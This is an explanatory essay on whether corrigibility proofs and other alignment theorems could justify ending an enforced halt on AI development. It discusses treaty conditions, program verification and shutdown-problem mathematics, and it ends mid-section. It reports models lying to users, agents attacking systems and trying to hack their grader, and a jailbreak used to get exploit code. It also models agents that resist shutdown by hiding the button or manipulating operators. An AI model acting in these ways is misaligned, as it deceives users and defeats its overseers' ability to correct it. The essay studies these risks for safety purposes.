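# Could theoretical alignment results, such as corrigibility proofs, settle a decision to resume AI development?

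## The decision to resume and the conditions proposed for it

Researchers, campaign groups and public figures have called for an enforced halt to building AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Under such a halt, someone would eventually have to decide whether to let development of more capable AI continue (the resumption decision). If researchers could prove mathematically that a certain kind of AI system will always let people switch it off, or will never act against its makers' intentions, the proof might justify ending the halt. The halt might become permanent if they instead proved that nobody can ever have such an assurance.

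### Trained networks, alignment and theorems

Today's leading AI systems are trained networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers called weights rather than from rules written by a person, as in older software. An automated process adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on the training task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Engineers can sometimes find features in the weights that are associated with particular inputs or outputs. But Scher and colleagues write that nobody can set the weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations that differ from its training.

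An AI system is aligned if its aims and behavior are what its makers or users intend. Training does not automatically produce alignment, because it rewards behavior that scores well, and behavior can score well for the wrong reasons. Scher and colleagues argue that current methods fall short, citing models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

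Corrigibility is a narrower property. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, and a corrigible agent accepts correction, modification and shutdown without working against them. This is useful because people could still repair such a system after giving it the wrong goal. But an agent will usually achieve less of its goal if it is shut down, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. The shutdown problem is the task of designing an agent that shuts down when told to, does not try to influence whether it is told to, and is otherwise competent.

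Much of the work on that problem belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, which aims to make alignment a well-defined problem. Researchers in this field prove theorems about formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of an agent, a program or an environment. An agent in such a model might be only a ranking of outcomes and a rule for choosing actions by that ranking. In a simpler case, a computer scientist can prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, which no amount of testing could establish. But the proof assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes, so a faulty chip may produce a wrongly sorted list even though the theorem is still true.

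### A treaty with conditions for its own end

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did agent foundations research for many years before turning to policy. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The limit is low enough to rule out a run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Existing models would stay in use, but the coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because these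 would otherwise let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limit.

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last potentially for decades, and they list what might end it:

- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
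- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

The list is tentative. The conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include" these, but the details are still open to debate, and world leaders might add others, such as a remedy for unemployment or the concentration of power.

The list does not include a theorem. One could clearly help with the record and the consensus, but not with the other two items, which concern institutions. Scher and colleagues think that even if alignment turned out to be quick to solve, leaders would want at least some years to deal with misuse, unemployment and other problems. A flawless proof of alignment in the second year of the treaty would therefore remove one obstacle to resuming development, but several others would remain.

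During a halt, researchers can build a track record only with the systems they are allowed to have, but the decision to resume concerns more capable systems. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, ten good years with weaker models would be uncertain evidence about stronger ones. The monitored project could partly address this by moving to more capable systems in small steps. A proof is attractive because a theorem that covers all agents of some kind also covers the ones nobody has built yet.

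MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, that acts by unanimous consent. Fundamental changes need an amendment that the whole Council accepts, and a conference reviews the agreement every three years. None of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, contains a test that would lift the restrictions if passed. Resuming would be a political act by two governments, and either could also leave on twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, and a decision to end the halt on those grounds would be unconnected with any finding about safety.

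### "Consensus", "guaranteed" and "proven"

Shorter public appeals state their conditions more briefly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which launched on 22 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (quoted in full in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on*). In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one form that this prohibition could take.

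The phrase "will be done safely" is a forecast about the developers as well as the system they build. A proof about a design would inform scientists about the system but tell them little about its developers. The sentence also doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. The signatories seem to have different standards in mind. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, wrote in the same release that scientists must find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to asking for a theorem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the Statement simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Engineers routinely meet such requirements without proving that harm is impossible.

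PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, sets the strictest condition. The October 2024 version of its proposal would allow developers to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only "if their safety can be guaranteed". An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters (weights), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, or if people expect its abilities to exceed GPT-4's. MIRI cites an estimate that about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, so the guarantee would apply to kinds of system that companies now build routinely.

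PauseAI does not define "guaranteed". It warns against relying fully on model evaluations, the tests that show what a finished model can do, so the guarantee would need more than good test results, and proof is the obvious candidate. PauseAI also acknowledges that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the ban would never end. It wants strong democratic control over any superintelligence even if the technology is safe.

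The word "proven" also appears in opinion polling. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI either until it is "proven safe and controllable" or ever. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the "never" group at 30%, which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI on that condition. For expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals, 40% wanted development stopped until such proof exists and 17% wanted it never developed. On a separate question, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

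The word "proven" probably should not be read strictly, since it is unlikely that many respondents had a theorem in mind. Further down the same page, the Future of Life Institute describes the same 64% as wanting "scientific agreement" that superhuman AI is safe. For the matching answer on expert-level AI, Bryson Gillette writes of development "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe". A mathematician would distinguish between proof, agreement and confirmation. Nearly three-quarters of respondents also favoured regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment, and drug companies prove that a medicine is safe through clinical trials.

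In the survey, about half of those who object to superhuman AI would drop the objection if shown enough evidence and the rest would not, a split that matters for any decision to resume. The result should be read with the sponsor's campaign in mind. The description respondents saw mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but it also told them that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop such systems, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first and the companies that build them fourth.

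### Slowing down without stopping

Some heads of AI companies now accept that progress needs limits but reject a halt. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the rate at which models improve without halting training or technical progress. His reasons are that AI now does much of the work of building the next AI and that progress has sped up sharply since the summer of 2026. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

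Under Amodei's plan, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Each leading company would give a resident team of evaluators employee-level access, so that it could examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for other companies to do the same. Coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments, would follow where possible.

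He wants time now for empirical research. A pause in 2023 would have helped little, he writes, because the models of that year were too weak to show the failures that matter, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers much more to study, and an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is much weaker for agent foundations, because someone proving theorems about ideal agents could have used the time in 2023 just as well.

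On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed a different scheme. It calls building smarter AI imperative and also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes its two principles in a piece of the same title. They are that the limits should evolve, and that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. His objection to the first principle is fair, since a limit that evolves can always be raised. The second could constrain the company if someone outside it judged the demonstration.

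*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They would loosen the limits as both confidence in alignment techniques and human abilities grow. On that view, even a sound proof of alignment would not be enough to remove the limits.

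### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

Nobody has yet had to end a halt in AI development. The closest precedent is a small episode that affected access to two finished models but not development. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after Anthropic unveiled them. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

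Most of what the public knows about the grounds for the order comes from Anthropic. On the day of the order, the company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had reported the method, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that many less capable models could find the same flaws.

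The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Fable 5 returned to the general public, but Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations with the government's approval. CyberScoop described an agreement under which Anthropic added new guardrails and classifiers, which are programs that screen for forbidden uses. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation stress-tested the classifiers first, according to Paubox's company blog, which also quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials and Anthropic had worked closely to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement describes a procedure but not a standard for approval. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the department, welcomed the outcome but saw the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode.

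The officials had to settle for much less than a guarantee. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself considers a model nobody can jailbreak "probably impossible". If the department had insisted on PauseAI's standard, Fable 5 would still be off the market.

### Where a theorem could count

Sorted by the evidence they call for, the conditions leave mathematics very different amounts of room.

| Condition | Who proposes it | Evidence it calls for | What a theorem could contribute |
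|---|---|---|---|
| Safety "guaranteed" | PauseAI | Proof, or something as strict | Could meet the condition, if it holds of the real system |
| Safety "proven" | Respondents to the Future of Life Institute poll | Proof on a strict reading, trials on a loose one | Could meet the strict reading |
| Scientific consensus | Signatories of the Statement; Scher and colleagues | Agreement among experts | Could help to bring agreement about |
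| Years of solved alignment problems | Scher and colleagues | Track record | Would count as one entry in the record |
| Sufficient safeguards at each threshold | OpenAI | Demonstration, of a kind left open | Could form part of the demonstration |
| Adequate time and safeguards | Amodei | Outside assessment | Little, since evaluators examine models, processes and conduct |
| Public support, democratic control, limits on misuse | Signatories of the Statement; PauseAI; Scher and colleagues | Political decisions and institutions | Nothing directly |

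In most rows, a theorem would have to work by persuading people, and there it has one advantage over other evidence. Scher and colleagues design their treaty for governments that do not trust each other, and both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to lift it. A track record is only as reliable as the reports behind it, and each side would suspect the other's evaluators. But either government could check every step of a fully formal proof on its own computers. It would still need inspectors to confirm that the network in the other side's data centre is the one the proof describes.

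## What a proof would have to establish to decide the question

A mathematical result settles whether to resume AI development if people who disagreed beforehand should make the same choice once they accept it. This test is demanding because one government may think that building more capable AI carries a small risk of catastrophe while another thinks the risk is large, and they may also differ over how much risk the benefits would justify. A result that changes only one government's position may be useful without settling the decision. No result could settle it for people who never want anyone to build superhuman AI.

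### From a theorem to a decision

Suppose that in the fifth year of a halt researchers prove that every agent of a certain design accepts shutdown. The conclusion that development may resume follows only with five premises:

1. Correctness: the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions.
2. Definition: the definitions capture the property that people wanted.
3. Applicability: the assumptions hold of the system that developers will build.
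4. Sufficiency: the property, if the system has it, is enough to make going ahead safe.
5. Recognition: those who decide can tell that all this is so.

A theorem can be true without helping to decide whether to resume development. If "accepts shutdown" means only that the agent never disables its off switch, an agent that talks its operators out of pressing the switch still meets the definition. If the theorem assumes an agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes, it does not cover a network that has no such ranking. Even an agent that shuts down on request can do great damage before anyone asks it to.

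The case for a permanent halt has almost the same structure. Someone who proves that no method can secure a certain property must also show that the property is necessary for safety, rather than sufficient for it.

### What a computer can check

Published proofs are less reliable than their reputation suggests. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gives several examples. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object, and neither could find a mistake in the other's proof.

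Proof-checking software removes nearly all of this doubt. A researcher writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. But the program cannot check whether the definitions match what the researcher meant.

A case from November 2026 shows that a formal theorem can be weaker than the claim it is meant to test. OpenAI had submitted an AI-generated Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and a committee of five specialists examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that for such a problem a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the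 theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. In a statement earlier that month, Douglas and colleagues described their work as checking that the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

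They at least had standard definitions to compare with, whereas alignment and corrigibility have none. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, discusses several things people mean by corrigibility in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024) and settles on roughly "does not resist shut-down/values-modification". Most definitions of alignment depend on the word "intended", which is just as hard to define. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith imagines a company whose written rules for its model, read literally, imply that the model should lie about its own safety-relevant properties when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. The people who wrote the rules never considered such a case, so it is unclear whether they intended the lie. Carlsmith thinks such puzzles matter little in practice, because nobody doubts the flagrant cases,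 such as a model that starts killing people. That seems right for many purposes, but a formal definition still has to draw the line somewhere, and a proof checker cannot verify that the line is in the right place.

Computer checking therefore secures correctness. Human judgement has to secure the other four premises.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a committee deciding whether to resume AI development estimates that resuming carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and it would accept 1%. Researchers then prove a theorem, and a computer verifies the proof. If the theorem is both applicable and sufficient, it eliminates the risk. Otherwise the risk stays at 20%. The committee estimates a 60% chance that the theorem is applicable and, if it is, a 50% chance that it is sufficient.

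The chance that both hold is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the remaining risk is

20% × (1 − 0.3) = 14%.

Even with a flawless proof, the risk is still fourteen times the 1% the committee would accept. To reduce it to 1%, the joint probability *q* of applicability and sufficiency would have to be 95%, since 20% × (1 − *q*) must equal 1%. If the two were equally likely, each would have to reach about 97.5%. Certainty about only one would not be enough, because if applicability were certain and sufficiency stayed at 50%, the risk would still be 10%.

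How high the joint probability must be depends on where someone starts:

| Risk before the theorem | Joint probability needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 98.9% |

The most worried people therefore need the strongest evidence of applicability and sufficiency. At the committee's joint probability of 30%, the theorem would do little to end the dispute, because it would change the decision only of someone who initially put the risk between 1% and about 1.4%.

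A theorem whose assumptions hold only roughly might still reduce the risk, so it is crude to assume that a theorem removes either all of the risk or none. If it halved the risk to 10% in the cases where its assumptions don't hold exactly, the total risk would be 0.7 × 10% = 7%, which is better than 14% but still too high for this committee.

The example also shows that research has value for a decision only if at least one of its possible outcomes would change the choice. The committee would keep the halt whether the risk was 20% or 14%, so the theorem alone has no such value. A follow-up study of applicability alone wouldn't change the choice either, since the best possible finding would leave the risk at 10%. A study of sufficiency alone could lower it to 8% at best. But a programme that investigated both would have a 30% chance of finding that both hold, and then the committee would resume.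 Anyone who funds the proofs during a halt therefore has reason to fund work on applicability and sufficiency too.

A committee that tolerated a 15% risk would instead resume development at 14%, and one that tolerated 25% would have resumed without the theorem. Two of the three committees wanted the halt to continue before the result and only one did afterwards, so they still disagreed about whether to resume.

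### Applicability and the dispute over program verification

Computer scientists argued about whether proofs apply to real systems long before anyone raised the question about AI. Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, argued in 1969 that programming is an exact science, in which pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it.

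De Millo and colleagues attacked this ambition ten years later. Their main argument was sociological. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to each other, reusing it and finding new proofs of it, and nobody would ever do that with a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also thought that nobody could build a reliable automatic verifier, and that even if someone did, it would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) reported that a colleague of the editor who was reprinting the paper had accused it of polemical overreach. The charge is fair on automation, as the Yang–Mills proof shows.

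Their argument about specifications has lasted better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and that step cannot itself be formal. For real software, the step is also large. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay. A programmer who did receive the message "VERIFIED" would know that the program matched its specification, but not how safe it was or what would happen outside the limits within which it worked.

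In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and so open to deductive proof, from programs that run on machines and have physical effects. Because nobody can prove by deduction alone what a physical object will do, he concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

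Angry letters followed, and the logician Jon Barwise explained the dispute to mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He reports that the more thoughtful defenders gave up the claim to certainty. Three of them said they aimed to make highly accurate predictions about programs running on computers. They argued that physical circuits behave so nearly like their mathematical counterparts that Fetzer's gap hardly matters, and that anyone who rejected this sort of reasoning would have to reject physics as well. Two others thought a proof could show only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

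Barwise thought both sides kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem is about the model. It carries over to the world if the model fits closely enough, which usually nobody can prove. This is true of all applied mathematics, including the mathematics used successfully to build bridges. Applying a theorem therefore depends on evidence for the fit, which can come from two places. Sometimes people built the thing themselves and understand it well enough to explain why the model fits. More often they only know that the model has predicted well so far. Barwise judged that models of programs and computers were better supported than most because they had evidence of the first kind.

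Engineers understand the arithmetic that a trained network performs about as well as they understand any other program. But a theorem about agents with goals needs a model in which the network has goals of a particular form, and nobody programmed those goals in by hand. The evidence for that model would have to come mostly from experiments, so even a purely theoretical proof of alignment would depend partly on the kind of testing that campaigners for "guaranteed" safety hoped to stop relying on. Fetzer was right that no such guarantee can be absolute, but a proof could still be as reliable as the evidence for its model.

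One practical difficulty that De Millo and colleagues raised also applies to AI. Software changes, and a verification of the old version need not hold for the new one, since altering a single line can wreck a large program. Developers alter networks by further training, which can change billions of weights, so a theorem's assumptions might hold in March but fail after an update in April. An agreement that lifted a halt because of a theorem would have to provide for repeated checks that the theorem still applied.

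The other is complacency. De Millo and colleagues warned that as engineers come to feel that a design is provably right, they remove the safeguards they had included in case they were wrong, and then any failure is massive. They called this the Titanic effect and cited Euclid, a programming language intended for verification. Its designers made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. In the worked example, suppose that developers respond to the theorem by dropping other precautions, so that the risk rises from 20% to 30% in the cases where the theorem falls short. The total risk is then 0.7 × 30% = 21%, so the proof has made resumption slightly more dangerous than before.

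### What would remain after alignment

Barwise also distinguished the question of whether a machine correctly carries out a given algorithm from the question of whether the whole system does the job people need done, which also depends on its surroundings and users. These questions correspond closely to applicability and sufficiency. He noted that many of the faults people call bugs are failures to foresee a situation or a use. He thought modelling the solar system was easy compared with modelling users, with their beliefs and desires.

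For AI, it matters how much of safety the word "alignment" covers. Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives one of the most careful answers. Carlsmith considers the alignment problem solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided a "loss of control". He defines loss of control narrowly, as rogue AIs ending up as the dominant actors on the planet. An AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from its operating environment.

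This leaves out a good deal, and Carlsmith is open about it. He sets aside several stricter standards:

- safety that extends to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build;
- safety cheap enough to keep up with reckless competitors;
- permanent safety from loss of control;
- safety for even the first few decades after superintelligence arrives;
- AI that completely shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

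Solving the problem in his sense is therefore "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control. The developer who solves it may have too little power compared with more careless rivals, or a rogue AI may already be operating outside human control. A treaty that had restrained rivals would make both situations less likely when development resumed, but it would have to keep restraining them afterwards, and a theorem about an AI's design cannot ensure that.

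Carlsmith's definition does not cover misuse. He describes a dictator who puts an AI general in command of his army and orders it to seize a neighbour's territory. If the general obeys, it has not gone rogue. Even a sound proof that the general always did what its user intended, and always handed back command when asked, would not protect the neighbouring country. The definition is also compatible with a totalitarian regime that has access to all the benefits of superintelligence and uses them mainly for bad ends.

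*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, an essay in favour of a global moratorium, lists more problems that would remain. Besides misuse and coups, it names mass unemployment, the treatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, moral error, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit without any seizure of power. It also argues that if developers give a superintelligence fixed values, they must get moral philosophy right beforehand. If they make it corrigible instead, people can correct it later, but the first person to control it could use it to take over the world, and if everyone has access, some will use it to do enormous harm. On this view, a theorem that made corrigible AI possible would increase some risks while reducing others.

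Carlsmith's best reply to this problem for the sufficiency premise is that safe, superintelligent help would be available for the remaining problems, including designing the next generation of AI and improving coordination between governments. He does not think that anyone now should try to solve the whole future in advance. A reader of the moratorium essay went further, arguing that once people can align an AI with someone's values, the remaining struggle over whose values to use is ordinary politics at very high stakes. The essay's author largely accepted this description but answered that in such a struggle "power-hungry people will win".

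Both sides expect the outcome to depend on who controls the system, so a shutdown theorem probably would not be enough on its own. If misuse alone carried a 2% risk, the committee in the worked example could not resume development even after a perfect proof that no AI would go rogue. It would also need limits on misuse, which Scher and colleagues list separately among the conditions for lifting their treaty.

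Requiring a proof of corrigibility could also demand too much. Carlsmith argues in his 2024 notes that avoiding an AI takeover does not strictly require corrigibility. Some AI agents might resist being shut down without wanting more power, much as most people would defend themselves against a murderer without wanting to rule the world. Such agents could live under laws and norms, like citizens or employees. Setting aside questions about AI's moral status, Carlsmith would still generally prefer AI that people can shut down. But if he is right that corrigibility is not strictly necessary, a proof that corrigible superintelligence is impossible would not by itself justify a permanent halt.

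### Whether those who decide could tell

Carlsmith also questions whether anyone needs a proof. In his view, success requires only that the AI behaves safely, whether or not anybody knows that it will, and he does not think people should aim to "prove" or "guarantee" it. But he dislikes what he calls "cross-your-fingers" strategies, in which developers go ahead without justified confidence. Confidence can come from observing behavior or from understanding design. A buyer can trust a solar cell after measuring how much electricity it produces, or by knowing how the manufacturer designed it. A theorem about an AI design gives the second kind of confidence. It would be most valuable where the first kind is unavailable. That includes the most important question here, whether an AI would seize power, because nobody can safely test that by giving it the chance.

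Officials would still have to judge what the theorem was worth. They could have a computer recheck the proof, but they would depend on specialists to assess the definitions, the assumptions and whether the result was sufficient. The Yang–Mills committee illustrates what this involves. Its members withheld OpenAI's material while they checked it, which caused enough controversy that on 25 November they released everything they still had, marking each item as unassessed. They also concluded that a group like theirs should not set its own policy on delays. A panel ruling on whether superpowers could resume building AI would face far more pressure than a committee reviewing theoretical physics, and it would have no standard definitions to go by.

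In a strategy update, MIRI (2024), the organisation behind the most detailed plan for a halt, wanted the halt to last until humanity's "justified confidence" in its understanding had drastically changed and until developers could keep the systems from malicious or incautious people. MIRI concedes in a footnote that regulators "may have a difficult time determining" when it is safe to move forward. The footnote mentions an alternative from Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, under which researchers would stop trying to build general AI from scratch and work on enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains into software. One attraction is that officials could more easily tell whether such a project had succeeded.

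Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be much harder to organise across borders, because a joint body could hardly evaluate a system without learning the algorithms behind it, and countries want to keep those secret. A formal proof reduces this difficulty only a little, because a government that distrusts the other side would still need to know how its network was built to check that the proof applies.

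Officials may also recognise a theorem and give it too much weight. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) divides safety problems by how visible they are to company leaders and policymakers. Leaders understand the legible problems and are unlikely to permit deployment until they are solved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy without solving them. Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Such work may do no good, or even cause harm, and Dai would rather researchers made the illegible problems visible to leaders.

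Few safety problems are easier to understand than an AI that refuses to be switched off. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes some that are harder to grasp, such as the concentration of power that could follow from highly coordinated AI economies, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. A proof that an AI would accept being switched off would solve neither problem, and it might remove the only reason for caution that most ministers understood.

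Readers of Dai's essay disputed its premise. One pointed out that serious problems are already visible and have stopped nobody. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. This objection is strong as an account of competition between companies, but weaker under an enforced halt, where development resumes only with the approval of officials, who will probably review the problems they know about. Dai also reports a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the legible problems may have to come first, because solving them builds the skills needed for the obscure ones. If so, a halt is the best time to work on a shutdown theorem, provided that officials do not treat a proof as the signal to resume. In the discussion under the essay, Dai suggested that the most important hidden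 problem may be that decision makers do not realise they are judging only by the problems they can see.

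## The shutdown problem and the theorems that make it hard

Nobody has yet proved a theorem that would persuade the committee in the worked example to resume. Most existing theorems about shutdown are negative. They identify kinds of agent that will interfere with their own off switch, given certain assumptions about the agent's preferences and how it acts on them.

### What the agent has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to three steps. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one goal for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, for an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.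 Soares and colleagues set five conditions for the result:

1. The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has reason to build other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

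Shutdown is a crude form of correction, and researchers studied it because it is a simple case of the wider problem of corrigibility. They did not expect anyone to attach a literal shutdown button to a real system.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) requires only that an agent obey the shutdown button, leave it alone and otherwise be competent. It omits the conditions about building other agents and repairing broken buttons, which Soares and colleagues count as part of corrigibility. Some systems already meet the narrower requirements. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has no information about being turned off and no way to prevent it. The problem concerns agents that have information about the button and can act on that information.

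### Why an ordinary agent interferes

Suppose that an agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 4, and that it expects a press with probability 0.5. If it leaves the button alone, its expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

If it can cut the probability of a press to 0.1, by hiding the button or reassuring its operators, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

An agent that maximises expected value therefore resists.

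Making shutdown more attractive, the obvious remedy, may lead the agent to seek it. If shutdown were worth 12, the agent would do best by making sure that someone pressed the button. Soares and colleagues point out that this could be very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

Their first two theorems state the dilemma generally. If an action serves the agent's normal goal less well than doing nothing but lowers the chance of a press, the agent will still prefer it when the value of shutdown is low enough. If the action instead raises the chance of a press, the agent will prefer it when the value of shutdown is high enough.

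The cost of interfering determines how much room the designer has. Suppose that interference lowers the value of continuing from 10 to 9, and that the agent can move the probability of a press from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9. With shutdown worth *s*, the agent prevents a press if

0.9 × 9 + 0.1*s* > 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*s*,

which means whenever *s* is below 7.75. A similar calculation shows that it causes a press whenever *s* is above 10.25.

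| Cost of interfering | Agent prevents a press if shutdown is worth less than | Agent causes a press if shutdown is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

The less effort an agent needs to influence its operators, the smaller its designers' margin for error, and more capable agents will probably need less effort. If an agent could influence its operators with almost no effort, its designers would have to make it value shutdown almost exactly as much as continuing, and keep the two values matched as its prospects changed.

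The 2015 results don't depend on anything specific to shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation, derives them from casino gambles and concludes that an expected-utility maximiser has an incentive to influence any event that affects its utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative result to decision problems with many steps, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. No single reward whose discounted total the agent maximises can meet all five of the 2015 conditions across that whole class.

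### Utility indifference

One way to keep the two values equal is to compensate the agent for shutdown. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

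In the example, the designer adds 6 to the value of shutdown, so that both outcomes are worth 10. The agent's expected value is then 10 whatever the probability of a press. If preventing a press would reduce the value of continuing to 9, the top-up falls to 5, both outcomes are worth 9, and the agent leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues define the top-up for each first action as

(expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does).

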